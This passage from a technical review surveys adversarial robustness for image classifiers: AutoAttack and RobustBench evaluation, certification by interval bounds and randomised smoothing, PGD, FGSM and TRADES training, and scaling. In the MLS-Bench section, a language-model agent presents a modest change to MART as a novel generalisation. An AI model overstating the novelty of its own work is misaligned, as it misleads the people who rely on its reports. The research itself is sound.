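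The rules exclude some defences that might be genuinely robust, and Croce and colleagues acknowledge that this could bias the leaderboard. They say they will relax the rules if someone develops a reliable standard test. Diffusion purifiers such as DiffPure are excluded because they add random noise.

A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, which its creators may share privately. The maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They can temporarily list a model without its weights, based on its creators' own AutoAttack results, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it later. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and a separate column shows the lowest accuracy found by any method.

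The software also prints a warning if Square Attack lowers robust accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient attacks, because a black-box attack that beats white-box ones is a sign of masked gradients. A model by Xiao and others prompted this warning, since Square Attack improved on the gradient attacks by more than 10 points there. When Croce and colleagues reran Square Attack on that model with 30 random starts instead of one, accuracy fell from AutoAttack's 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack had therefore exposed most of the model's false robustness, but its accuracy estimate was still more than twice the one found with 30 starts.

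### Limits of a fixed suite

A designer who runs AutoAttack on every draft of a defence and keeps the drafts that score well may end up selecting for whatever makes its four attacks fail, even without intending to cheat. The maintainers invite adaptive attacks to address this, which only works if people make them. Attacks can also become specialised to particular defences. Croce and colleagues warned that some attacks might already have overfitted to two well-known defences because researchers had tested new attacks on them so often. The best and second-best attacks on Mądry's public CIFAR-10 network differed by just 0.03 points.

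Later work has found attacks stronger than AutoAttack on models that AutoAttack can handle. Talluri cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. It addresses cases in which the gradient of one term in the loss outweighs that of the other and sends the search in a poor direction. The numerator of the DLR loss also has two terms, and dividing by the scale of the logits does not balance them.

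Running a full attack suite takes a lot of compute, so researchers take shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) omits FAB because it did little against the chosen models, and tests on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, a quarter of the test set. Its scores are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. With that many images, a robust accuracy near 70% has a standard error of 0.9 points. Comparing models on the same images is still fair, but the scores are too imprecise to place a new model among leaderboard entries that differ by half a point.

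Even the right attack may not help if it is poorly implemented. *AttackBench* (2024) compares more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in over 800 configurations and finds that very few outperform the rest. Each attack gets the same number of passes through the network. The benchmark plots the network's robust accuracy against ε for every attack, then draws a curve of the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each ε. An attack's optimality score is 100% if its curve matches this lowest curve, and the score falls as the area between the two curves grows.

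*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) reports that Auto-PGD scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. It attributes such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some implementations crashed or mishandled the class labels. A paper that says only "we used Auto-PGD" therefore omits important implementation details. The scores compare each attack with the best results from the attacks tested, so 100% means that no rival did better, though all of them may have missed the true worst case.

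### Averages inside the ball and across images

Robust accuracy takes the worst case within each ball and then the average over the test images. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, replace the worst case with an average. Their probabilistic robustness is the chance that the label stays correct when the perturbation is random:

PR(x, ε) = P(f(x + δ) = y), with δ drawn from a chosen distribution over the ball

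If a classifier misclassifies one in 10,000 points sampled from the ℓ∞ ball around an image, its probabilistic robustness (PR) on that image is 99.99%, but the image counts as a failure in robust accuracy. PR is more informative for a camera with a noisy sensor, but it means little against an attacker who can search for the misclassified point. PR also depends on the distribution chosen for sampling.

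PRBench compares 229 models trained by 13 methods on seven datasets. Adversarial training usually improved probabilistic robustness (PR), meaning resistance to random noise, more than methods designed for it did, and it also improved worst-case robustness. The methods designed for PR were weaker against attacks, but they kept higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance.

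Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, still consider the worst perturbation inside the ball but object to averaging over images, since a good average can hide very weak ones. They deliberately mislabel some training images, called canaries. To choose them, they train a reference model and compute m(x) − ε‖∇m(x)‖₁ for each training image, where m is the lead of the true class over the runner-up. By the dual-norm rule, this estimates how much of the lead would survive the worst perturbation. They relabel the images with the lowest values as the runner-up class and train a new model. For each canary that the new model has learned to mislabel, they then use a targeted 20-step PGD attack to try to recover the true label.

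The test used an adversarially trained model and canaries, which are training images given a wrong label while similar images keep the right one. With 1% of the training images turned into canaries, the attack succeeded on 91.10% of them at 8/255, compared with 36.82% for a conventional attack on ordinary images. The gap shows that vulnerability varies greatly between inputs, but a canary should be easy to push back to its true class because of those similar images. The 91.10% figure therefore does not estimate how often an attacker could fool the model on difficult but correctly labelled photographs.

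### Interval bounds on one unit

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires a proof for each image, which attacks can't supply. Interval bound propagation (IBP) obtains such a proof by passing ranges through the network instead of single values. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) uses IBP in training.

Take a unit with weights (1, −2), input (0.5, 0.5) and ε = 0.1. Each input value can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The output x₁ − 2x₂ is lowest when x₁ is low and x₂ is high:

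0.4 − 2 × 0.6 = −0.8

It is highest in the opposite case:

0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = −0.2

So the output lies in [−0.8, −0.2], and a ReLU maps it to 0 for every perturbation within the attacker's budget.

IBP repeats this calculation layer by layer until it has a range for each logit. If the cat logit is at least 1.1 and no other logit can exceed 1.0, the classifier outputs "cat" for every input in the ball. If the dog logit could reach 1.3, IBP can't certify the label, because the lowest cat logit and the highest dog logit might not occur at the same input.

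The ranges are exact for a single unit but too wide for a whole network. Suppose two units both copy x₁ and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The difference is always 0, but IBP gives both copies the range [0.4, 0.6], ignores that they are equal, and returns [−0.2, 0.2]. Such errors build up with depth. Stronger verifiers track some of the relations between units and split the problem into cases, such as a ReLU being on or off, and bound each case separately. This can determine exactly whether the network is robust on a given input, but it takes exponential time in the worst case.

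### Certified beside attacked accuracy

Melis and colleagues applied such a verifier to adversarially trained networks. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, their network had 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but the verifier failed to certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so they list its certified accuracy as about zero. Failing to prove robustness is only weak evidence against it, and the network's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 42%.

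Researchers get useful certificates by training networks to minimise a loss computed from the IBP ranges, which makes those ranges tighter. Surprisingly, more accurate bounds have given worse results in training, possibly because they make the loss harder to optimise. Melis and colleagues combine the IBP loss with a term that trains the network to match, on attacked images, the probabilities an adversarially trained teacher gives for the clean images. The table compares their student with that teacher and with two other certified networks at 8/255. The IBP row comes from *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025), and SortNet is a network with a special design.

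| CIFAR-10 network | Clean | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Student trained for certificates | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Network trained with IBP | 48.9% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | not given | 40.39% |

The student's true robust accuracy lies between 35.84% and 36.69%, so a better attack could lower the upper bound by at most 0.85 points. Getting the bounds this close reduced clean accuracy by almost 20 points.

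SortNet gets its higher figure because *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) builds it so that no output changes by more than the ℓ∞ size of the input change. A perturbation of ε can then lower the winning score by at most ε and raise a rival by at most ε, so any lead above 2ε certifies the prediction. At 8/255 the required lead is 0.063, and checking it takes one forward pass. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) calls methods of this kind the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" at this budget. With extra training images from a diffusion model, *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) raised the best certified accuracy to about 42%.

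The best accuracy under attack is far higher. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* lists a network by Bartoldson and others as first on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard. That network keeps about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack. The gap of more than 30 points is partly due to verifiers being unable to handle such a network. But it also reflects a real difference in robustness, since the student above falls to 36.69% under attack and would be far down the leaderboard.

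On MNIST, the gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack has almost closed. At ε = 0.3, Melis and colleagues certify 93.98% of the test digits, and their network correctly classifies 94.64% under AutoAttack. A small perturbation budget also narrows the gap on CIFAR-10, where the corresponding figures at ε = 2/255 are 65.08% and 68.39%.

A certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has a bug. Talluri cites the benchmark SoundnessBench, which revealed bugs in three established verifiers.

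### Why randomised smoothing is weak in the ℓ∞ norm

Randomised smoothing certifies large networks without looking inside them. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and returns the most common label. Cohen and others proved that if at least a share p of noisy copies receive that label, it can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Since p comes from a sample, the guarantee holds with high probability and not with certainty.

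An ℓ2 certificate from randomized smoothing is hard to convert to ℓ∞ because it has to reach the corners of the ℓ∞ ball. For an input with n dimensions, these lie at an ℓ2 distance of ε√n, or 1.74 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. With noise of standard deviation σ = 0.25, the classifier would have to give the same label to all but about two in a trillion noisy copies of the image, which no feasible sample can establish. With σ = 1, the same label on 96% of copies is enough, but the standard deviation of the noise then equals the whole pixel range, and the noise hides most of the picture.

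*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports CIFAR-10 certificates for 44.3% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.75, falling to 12.5% at 2.0. Covering the corners of an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 requires an ℓ2 radius near the upper end of that range, where few images are certified. At 2/255, the corners are only 0.43 from the center, and smoothing does well. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (2024) certifies 71.8% of images at 2/255, more than Melis and colleagues do with deterministic proofs.

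Converting an ℓ2 certificate to an ℓ∞ one gives a weaker guarantee for larger images. An ImageNet photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so covering the usual ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of 6.1. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* certifies 32.7% of ImageNet images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5, which guarantees an ℓ∞ budget of just under 1/255.

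## Training a classifier on its own worst-case inputs

Adversarial training runs an attack on every training image and updates the network's weights using the result. The most robust networks in Croce and Hein's comparison were all trained this way. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it with FGSM in 2014. Mądry and colleagues used PGD instead, and most later methods are modifications of theirs.

### The min-max objective

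Adversarial training tries to solve this problem:

min_θ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The objective is to choose the weights θ that minimize the average loss after an attacker replaces each image with the highest-loss image in its ℓ∞ ball. The attacker acts after the weights are chosen and knows them, so the formula expresses the white-box threat model. Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939.

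The inner maximisation finds the attack, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier against it. If the inner maximum for an image is below log 2, no perturbation in the ball can produce a wrong label. PGD may miss the maximum, though, so a low training loss is evidence of robustness but does not prove it.

The training loop, with learning rate r and an attack of N steps, is:

```
for each epoch:
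    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        δ = random values between −ε and ε
        repeat N times:
            g = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to δ
            δ = δ + α · sign(g)
            clip δ to between −ε and ε
            clip x + δ to between 0 and 1
        h = gradient of L(θ, x + δ, y) with respect to θ
        θ = θ − r · h
```

The attack has to run again for every batch because the weights have changed and the old perturbations may no longer be the worst ones. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting PGD within a batch, since each image gets a new random start in the next epoch.

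### Danskin's theorem

The last two lines of the loop treat δ as a constant, although the worst δ depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem explains why this can be correct. Write φ(θ) for the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over the ball. If the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously with θ and δ, and a single perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

∇φ(θ) = ∇θ L(θ, x + δ*, y)

A small change in the weights does move the worst perturbation, but this movement has no first-order effect on the maximum.

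A linear classifier makes this easy to check. Take weights w = (2, −1), an input x = (0.5, 0.2) from the positive class and ε = 0.1. The score w·x is 0.8. The worst perturbation is (−0.1, +0.1), which moves the input to (0.4, 0.3) and lowers the score to 0.5. For any weights, the worst-case score is w·x − 0.1(|w₁| + |w₂|). Its derivatives with respect to w₁ and w₂ are 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 and 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 here. These are the entries of the perturbed input, so they match the gradient of the score with that input held fixed.

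Real networks break the theorem's assumptions because ReLU and max-pooling units have kinks where the derivative doesn't exist. Mądry and colleagues argue that these points have measure zero, so training should practically never land on one. A more serious problem is that PGD may stop at a local maximum. To handle this, they apply the theorem to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. A weight update then lowers the worst loss in that region, but the loss elsewhere in the ball could rise.

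When several perturbations tie for the highest loss, the gradient at one of them may not give a descent direction for the worst-case loss. Suppose two perturbations tie, and a change in the weights that lowers the loss at one raises it at the other. A step based on the first alone then raises the worst-case loss. This contradicts a corollary stated by Mądry and colleagues, that the gradient at any maximiser gives a descent direction if it isn't zero.

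The theorem motivates the method but doesn't guarantee that it works on a deep network. The better evidence comes from experiments by Mądry and colleagues, in which the loss on attacked training images fell steadily throughout training.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mądry and colleagues trained a network with two convolutional layers on MNIST at ε = 0.3, generating each training example with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. It labelled 98.8% of clean digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 random starts. The same architecture with ordinary training reached 99.2% on clean digits but only 6.4% under FGSM, a weaker, single-step attack.

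The CIFAR-10 experiments used a residual network and a version with layers ten times as wide. During training, PGD perturbed each input in seven steps of 2/255, within a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | unaltered | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard width | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard width | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
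| Ten times wider | unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Ten times wider | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Ten times wider | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result significant but "still far from satisfactory". PGD training lowered the wide network's clean accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the trained network misclassified more than half of the attacked images.

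"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" argued that robustness needs a larger network. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the ℓ∞ boxes around them, so a robust classifier needs a more complicated decision boundary. On CIFAR-10, though, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and robust accuracy by only 2.1.

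The effect was stronger on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues started with a network that had two filters in its first convolutional layer and four in its second, and kept doubling its size. Small networks that had learned to classify digits with ordinary training gave every image the same label when trained with PGD. A constant answer is right on about a tenth of the digits whatever the attacker does, and a network too small to separate the boxes around the images may not be able to get a lower worst-case loss with predictions that depend on the image. As the networks grew, the loss on attacked images fell.

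The first layer of the full-sized MNIST network used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Together with the ReLU, such a filter computes max(0, ax − b), which is zero for any pixel value below a threshold. If an attacker can't push a dark pixel over the threshold, changing that pixel doesn't affect the filter's output. The gradient is also zero below the threshold, which may partly explain why the gradient-free Square Attack does so well on MNIST models. When Mądry and colleagues built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting models on every test image.

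### Training on one-step attacks

The FGSM rows of the table show a failure called label leaking. FGSM makes a very restricted set of adversarial examples, and the perturbation depends on the true label, so the network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. That would explain why both FGSM-trained networks did better on attacked images than on clean ones.

One step takes much less computation than seven, so researchers kept looking for a way to make FGSM training work. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) presents one that needs only one extra line of code. The method starts from a random point in the ball, takes one sign step of size α, and clips the result to the ball. The table gives the paper's CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 against 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

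| Attack used in training | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from the previous batch's perturbation | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| FGSM from a random start, α = 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% |

Wong and colleagues say the repaired method is as effective as PGD training. That is consistent with the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues had reported for PGD training, but PGD training with Wong and colleagues' own faster schedule was still 4.6 points ahead. The robustness does seem real. On small MNIST networks, where an exact verifier could determine for every image whether a perturbation within ε = 0.1 would cause a misclassification, the verified accuracy was 96.8% after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD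 training.

The two zeros in the table come from catastrophic overfitting, in which training looks normal until accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to zero, even on the training images. Wong and colleagues, who named the problem, recovered part of the lost robustness by checking PGD accuracy on a small batch during training and stopping when it collapsed. With the original FGSM, this gave 38.86% accuracy under PGD.

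Researchers disagree about why a random start helps. Wong and colleagues suggest that training examples need to span the whole ball, whereas plain FGSM moves each value by exactly ε or not at all. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) rejects this explanation and argues that a random start helps because it makes the perturbation smaller, and FGSM's linear approximation to the loss is more accurate over shorter distances.

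To calculate the size of the effect, suppose the sign step pushes a value upwards with α = ε = 8/255. If the random start was below the original value, the final change is between 0 and ε. Otherwise, clipping leaves it at ε. The average change is 0.75ε, or 6/255. With α = 10/255, it is about 6.9/255. With α = 16/255, every value ends up at the edge of the ball wherever it started, so the average is the full 8/255 and the benefit disappears. This matches the table, but the same three rows would also fit Wong and colleagues' explanation, because a step of 16/255 produces only corners. The stronger objection to their explanation is that PGD training works well with perturbations at the corners, provided it uses several steps to find a good one.

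The random start also only postpones the problem in some settings. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* finds that the random start fails at larger ε, and in *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* (2021), robust accuracy fell to zero after about 70 epochs. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) argues that the ability to recover from a collapse is what matters. In its experiment, training with a random start collapsed after about 15,000 batches. FGSM training without a random start kept its robustness when a few batches of PGD training followed each collapse.

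Later fixes change the starting point or the loss. GradAlign adds a penalty that keeps the gradients at the clean and perturbed images similar, so that a single gradient step better approximates the worst-case perturbation. *Boosting Fast Adversarial Training with Learnable Adversarial Initialization* trains a second network to choose the starting point. The resulting classifier has 52.81% accuracy under ten-step PGD, compared with 53.33% for PGD training, and takes a third of the time to train. According to *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm* (2024), research on these methods still hasn't adequately explained why the collapse happens.

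### Robust overfitting

PGD training can also fail, but more slowly. With ordinary training, deep networks usually keep improving on test images, or at least don't get worse, long after they have fitted the training set. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) reports that adversarially trained networks do get worse. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first cut the learning rate, and then declined while the loss on attacked training images kept falling. This robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which the network loses its robustness on the training images too.

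| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | At the end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The fix is to stop training early and keep the best version of the network. Rice and colleagues tried many alternatives, including penalties on large weights, smoother learning-rate schedules, and augmentation methods that mask or blend training images. None did better than early stopping alone, except for adding unlabelled images. This gave a better network at some epochs, but results varied widely between epochs.

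The best accuracies in the table are slightly too high because Rice and colleagues used the test set to choose when to stop training. A fair procedure would make that choice on a separate set of images. But choosing the epoch on the test set can't explain a drop of eight points on CIFAR-10 or 23 on ImageNet.

### The cost of the inner loop

Ordinary training takes one forward and one backward pass per batch. An N-step attack adds N more of each, so adversarial training takes about N + 1 times as much computation. The factor is eight for Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, 41 for their MNIST network and two for FGSM training.

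"Free" adversarial training, by Shafahi and others, avoids the extra passes by computing the gradients for the weights and the input in one backward pass. It updates both at once, so the weights change after every attack step. It repeats each batch several times, eight in the usual CIFAR-10 version, so that the perturbation can build up, and divides the number of epochs by the same factor.

Wong and colleagues found that much of the cost had nothing to do with the attack. They borrowed two techniques from a contest in fast training: a learning rate that rises and then falls over a short run, and arithmetic with fewer bits. With these, PGD training reached 45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in ten epochs and 17 minutes on one graphics card. Free training also took 17 minutes, and FGSM with a random start took six. On the same hardware, Mądry and colleagues' original code needed 205 epochs and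 about 83 hours. (Their network was also much wider, so the schedule doesn't deserve all the credit.)

On ImageNet, FGSM training took 12 hours on four GPUs, while free training took 52 hours. Against perturbations of up to 4/255, the two methods had similar robust accuracy (30.2% for FGSM training and 31.1% for free training), but free training's clean accuracy was five percentage points higher.

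### The TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues train only on attacked images, so their loss has no separate term for clean accuracy. TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, adds one. It starts from the observation that a classifier can fail on an attacked image for two separate reasons. Either it already mislabels the clean image, or it labels the clean image correctly but some point in the ball gets a different label. These cases can't overlap, so their probabilities add up:

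robust error = natural error + boundary error

Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network has a natural error of 12.7% and a robust error of 54.2% under 20 PGD steps, so its boundary error is 41.5%.

Both errors are computed by counting wrong labels, so gradient descent can't minimise them directly. Cross-entropy is a suitable substitute for the natural error. A mislabelled image has a loss of at least log 2, so the error rate is never more than the average loss divided by log 2.

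The boundary error depends on whether the prediction changes between x and x + δ. With two classes and a single score f whose sign gives the label, it changes when f(x) and f(x + δ) have opposite signs, so one can penalise small or negative values of their product. With more classes, TRADES compares the two lists of probabilities, p at the clean image and q at the attacked one, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

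KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero if the lists are identical and positive otherwise. The full objective is

min_θ E [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

For the cat picture from the first section, the clean probabilities are 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035, and the clean loss is 0.35. If the worst perturbation gives logits of 1.2, 1.5 and −1.0, the probabilities become 0.406, 0.549 and 0.045, and the divergence is 0.19. With β = 6, the loss on this picture is about 1.5, three quarters of which comes from the divergence.

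β sets the price of an unstable prediction relative to a wrong one. At β = 0 this is ordinary training. As β rises, the network gives up clean accuracy to keep its output constant across the ball. The usual value on CIFAR-10 is 6, which *SORA* (2026) uses with a ten-step inner attack. That attack climbs the divergence instead of the cross-entropy, and it has to start away from the original image, where the divergence is at its minimum of zero and has no gradient.

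The second term never uses the true label. If the network classifies a clean image of a cat as a dog, the divergence encourages that same prediction throughout the ball, and only the first term counteracts this. The divergence also isn't a strict bound on the boundary error, because two classes at 50.1% and 49.9% can swap probabilities, changing the predicted label, with almost no divergence. *THAT* (2021) argues that with very many classes, the divergence's sum over classes can come to depend mostly on those with tiny probabilities.

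TRADES won the final round of an attack-and-defence contest at NeurIPS 2018, and researchers saw it as a substantial advance on PGD training. Its reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.6%. But Rice and colleagues got 56.8% from plain PGD training with early stopping, and when they trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. TRADES's advantage on CIFAR-10 had therefore come largely from stopping training early. Its parameter β is still useful because it directly controls the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

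### Perturbing the weights as well

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) adds another worst case, this time over the weights:

min_θ max_v E [ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ + v, x + δ, y) ]

Here v is a small change to the weights, limited in each layer in proportion to the size of that layer's weights. After attacking a batch of images, AWP moves the weights a little in the direction that increases the loss, computes the training gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. The aim is to narrow the gap between training and test robustness, which grows in robust overfitting. AWP can be added to PGD training or to TRADES.

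### AI agents as designers of training methods

*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang et al., 2026) tests whether language-model agents can invent better machine-learning methods. One of its 140 tasks is ℓ∞ adversarial training. The agent may rewrite the inner attack and the training loss, but not the networks, the optimiser, the learning-rate schedule or the attacks used for testing. Its method must work in four settings: a small network on MNIST, two networks on CIFAR-10 and one on CIFAR-100. The agent sees the code and results of ordinary training, PGD training, TRADES, TRADES with AWP, and MART, a relative of TRADES that puts more weight on images the network classifies with low confidence. It gets at most 20 actions, three of which can be test runs, and no web search.

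Lyu and colleagues scale scores so that the worst existing method gets 0 and the best gets 50 on each measure. Their trustworthy learning area contains this task and seven others, such as backdoor filtering and privacy. The best human methods averaged 45.6 in this area. GPT-5.4 came closest with 39.4, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro (33.5), Qwen 3.6 Plus (31.2), Claude Opus 4.6 (27.6) and DeepSeek-V3.2 (26.2). These averages are only a rough guide to any one task, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

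The submissions themselves are more informative about adversarial training. GPT-5.4 changed the inner attack to climb cross-entropy plus a margin term, which makes sense given that switching between those two losses strengthens PGD. Its training loss gave each image a weight of

0.35 + 0.65 · max(1 − p_y, s)

where p_y is the probability of the true class on the clean image and s is a number between 0 and 1 that rises as the true class loses its lead. Images near the boundary therefore count for more. The expert reviewers called this the most distinctive of the five methods, and noted that only GPT-5.4 had considered the margin explicitly. It had also done by far the least visible reasoning, about 5,000 characters.

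Qwen 3.6 Plus stayed closer to the existing methods. It kept the TRADES attack and used the loss

L_clean + w · L_adv + 6w · KL, with w = 1 − (probability of the true class on the attacked image)

The agent presented this method as a novel generalisation of MART, although the main change is that the weight depends on the attacked image instead of the clean one. It was the best of the five agents' methods on both CIFAR datasets and the worst on MNIST. The reviewers think the weighting helps on hard problems and destabilises training on easy ones. That is plausible, but confirming it would require a run without the weighting.

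## What data, model size and compute have bought

The leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255 under AutoAttack, compared with 44.04% for the network that Mądry and colleagues trained. Both networks were trained adversarially with PGD. Most of the gain has come from training larger networks on far more images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues trained the leading network and estimated how much further this approach can go.

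### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table lists the main advances on RobustBench, most of them under the names of the people who proposed them. A WideResNet-34-10 has 34 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic design.

| Year | Method | Extra training images | Network (approximate parameters) | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Mądry and others | none | WideResNet-34-10 (46M) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
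| 2019 | TRADES | none | WideResNet-34-10 (46M) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Carmon and others | unlabelled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 (36M) | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Gowal and others | photographs | WideResNet-70-16 (267M) | 91.10% | 65.88% |
| 2023 | Wang and others | 50M synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 (267M) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and others | 300M synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 (366M) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

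Other entries on the leaderboard help separate the effects of data and size. Without extra photographs, the large network trained by Gowal and others reached only 57.20%, so the photographs added almost nine points. By contrast, in a 2021 method that used a million synthetic images, increasing the network from 36 to 267 million parameters added 3.5 points. With 100 million synthetic images, a small 18-layer network reached 58.63%, more than the 267-million-parameter network of Gowal and others reached without extra data.

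MeanSparse scores higher than the leader under AutoAttack. It takes Bartoldson's trained network and adds an operator that removes small deviations of the network's internal features from their average. This raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%, but an adaptive attack that combined Auto-PGD with a BPDA stand-in for the operator cut it to 73.10%. RobustBench ranks models by the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved, so MeanSparse was second in April 2026. When its proposers added the same operator to an older network with 71.07% robust accuracy, the adaptive attack cut accuracy to 68.94%, so the operator had apparently made that network easier to attack while making it look stronger.

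The leader is now two years old. Bunzel noted in July 2026 that the newest model on RobustBench dated from 2024.

### ImageNet at 4/255

Progress on ImageNet has been similar, with a larger recent gain. In 2020, Rice and colleagues' best network had 37.3% robust accuracy under PGD. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, reached 71.0% under AutoAttack with their method, AdvXL. The table compares AdvXL with earlier networks on a 5,000-image test set.

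| Network | Parameters | Training images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobArch-L | 104M | 1.28M | 73.5% | 48.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87M | 1.28M | 76.6% | 53.5% |
| Swin-L | 197M | 1.28M | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| AdvXL, ViT-g/14 | 1,013M | about 1.3 billion | 83.9% | 71.0% |

(AdvXL isn't on the RobustBench leaderboard that Bunzel used, where a MeanSparse network led with 62.12%. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, give 62.3% for a Swin-L, but on 1,000 images, where the standard error is 1.5 points.)

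Most of AdvXL's images come from the web and have captions instead of class labels. To train on them, AdvXL uses the text encoder from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to give an image and its caption similar features. The attack perturbs an image so that its features match the wrong captions, and the image network learns to match the right caption despite the perturbation.

Adversarially training a billion-parameter network would normally take too much compute. AdvXL does most of its training on images shrunk to 84 × 84 pixels, using a two-step attack, and finishes with a short run on full-size images using a three-step attack. Training took about 12 times the compute used for the previous best model, compared with about 250 times without these shortcuts.

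More varied training data improved robustness even when the amount of training stayed the same. Drawing the same total number of training images from a collection of 13 million instead of 1.28 million raised ViT-L's accuracy under 20-step PGD by 1.4 points. The larger ViT-H beat ViT-L by 0.2 points when both were trained on the small collection and by 2.2 points when both were trained on the large one. Larger networks therefore seem to need more data to benefit from their size.

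### Why robustness needs more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that a training set big enough for high clean accuracy can be far too small for robustness. In their Gaussian model, each example belongs to class y = +1 or y = −1 and has n input values, x = yμ + noise. The vector μ is fixed but unknown to the learner, and its entries have typical size 1. The noise on each value has standard deviation σ.

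Given a single labelled example (x, y), the learner can estimate μ as w = yx and classify a new input x′ by the sign of w·x′. For a new input from the positive class, this score averages about n, because each of the n coordinates contributes about 1. The noise in the score is roughly σ²√n. If σ is at most a small constant times n^(1/4), the noise is much smaller than n, and one example is enough for 99% accuracy.

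An attacker with budget ε can lower the score by ε Σ|wᵢ|. The noise in w doesn't cancel in this sum because the sum uses absolute values. When σ is well above 1, the typical entry has size 0.8σ, so the attacker can remove about 0.8εσn, which is more than the whole score if ε exceeds 1.25/σ. Averaging k examples divides the noise in w by √k, and the amount the attacker can remove falls with it. The learner therefore needs k to grow in proportion to ε²σ², or ε²√n at the largest allowed σ.

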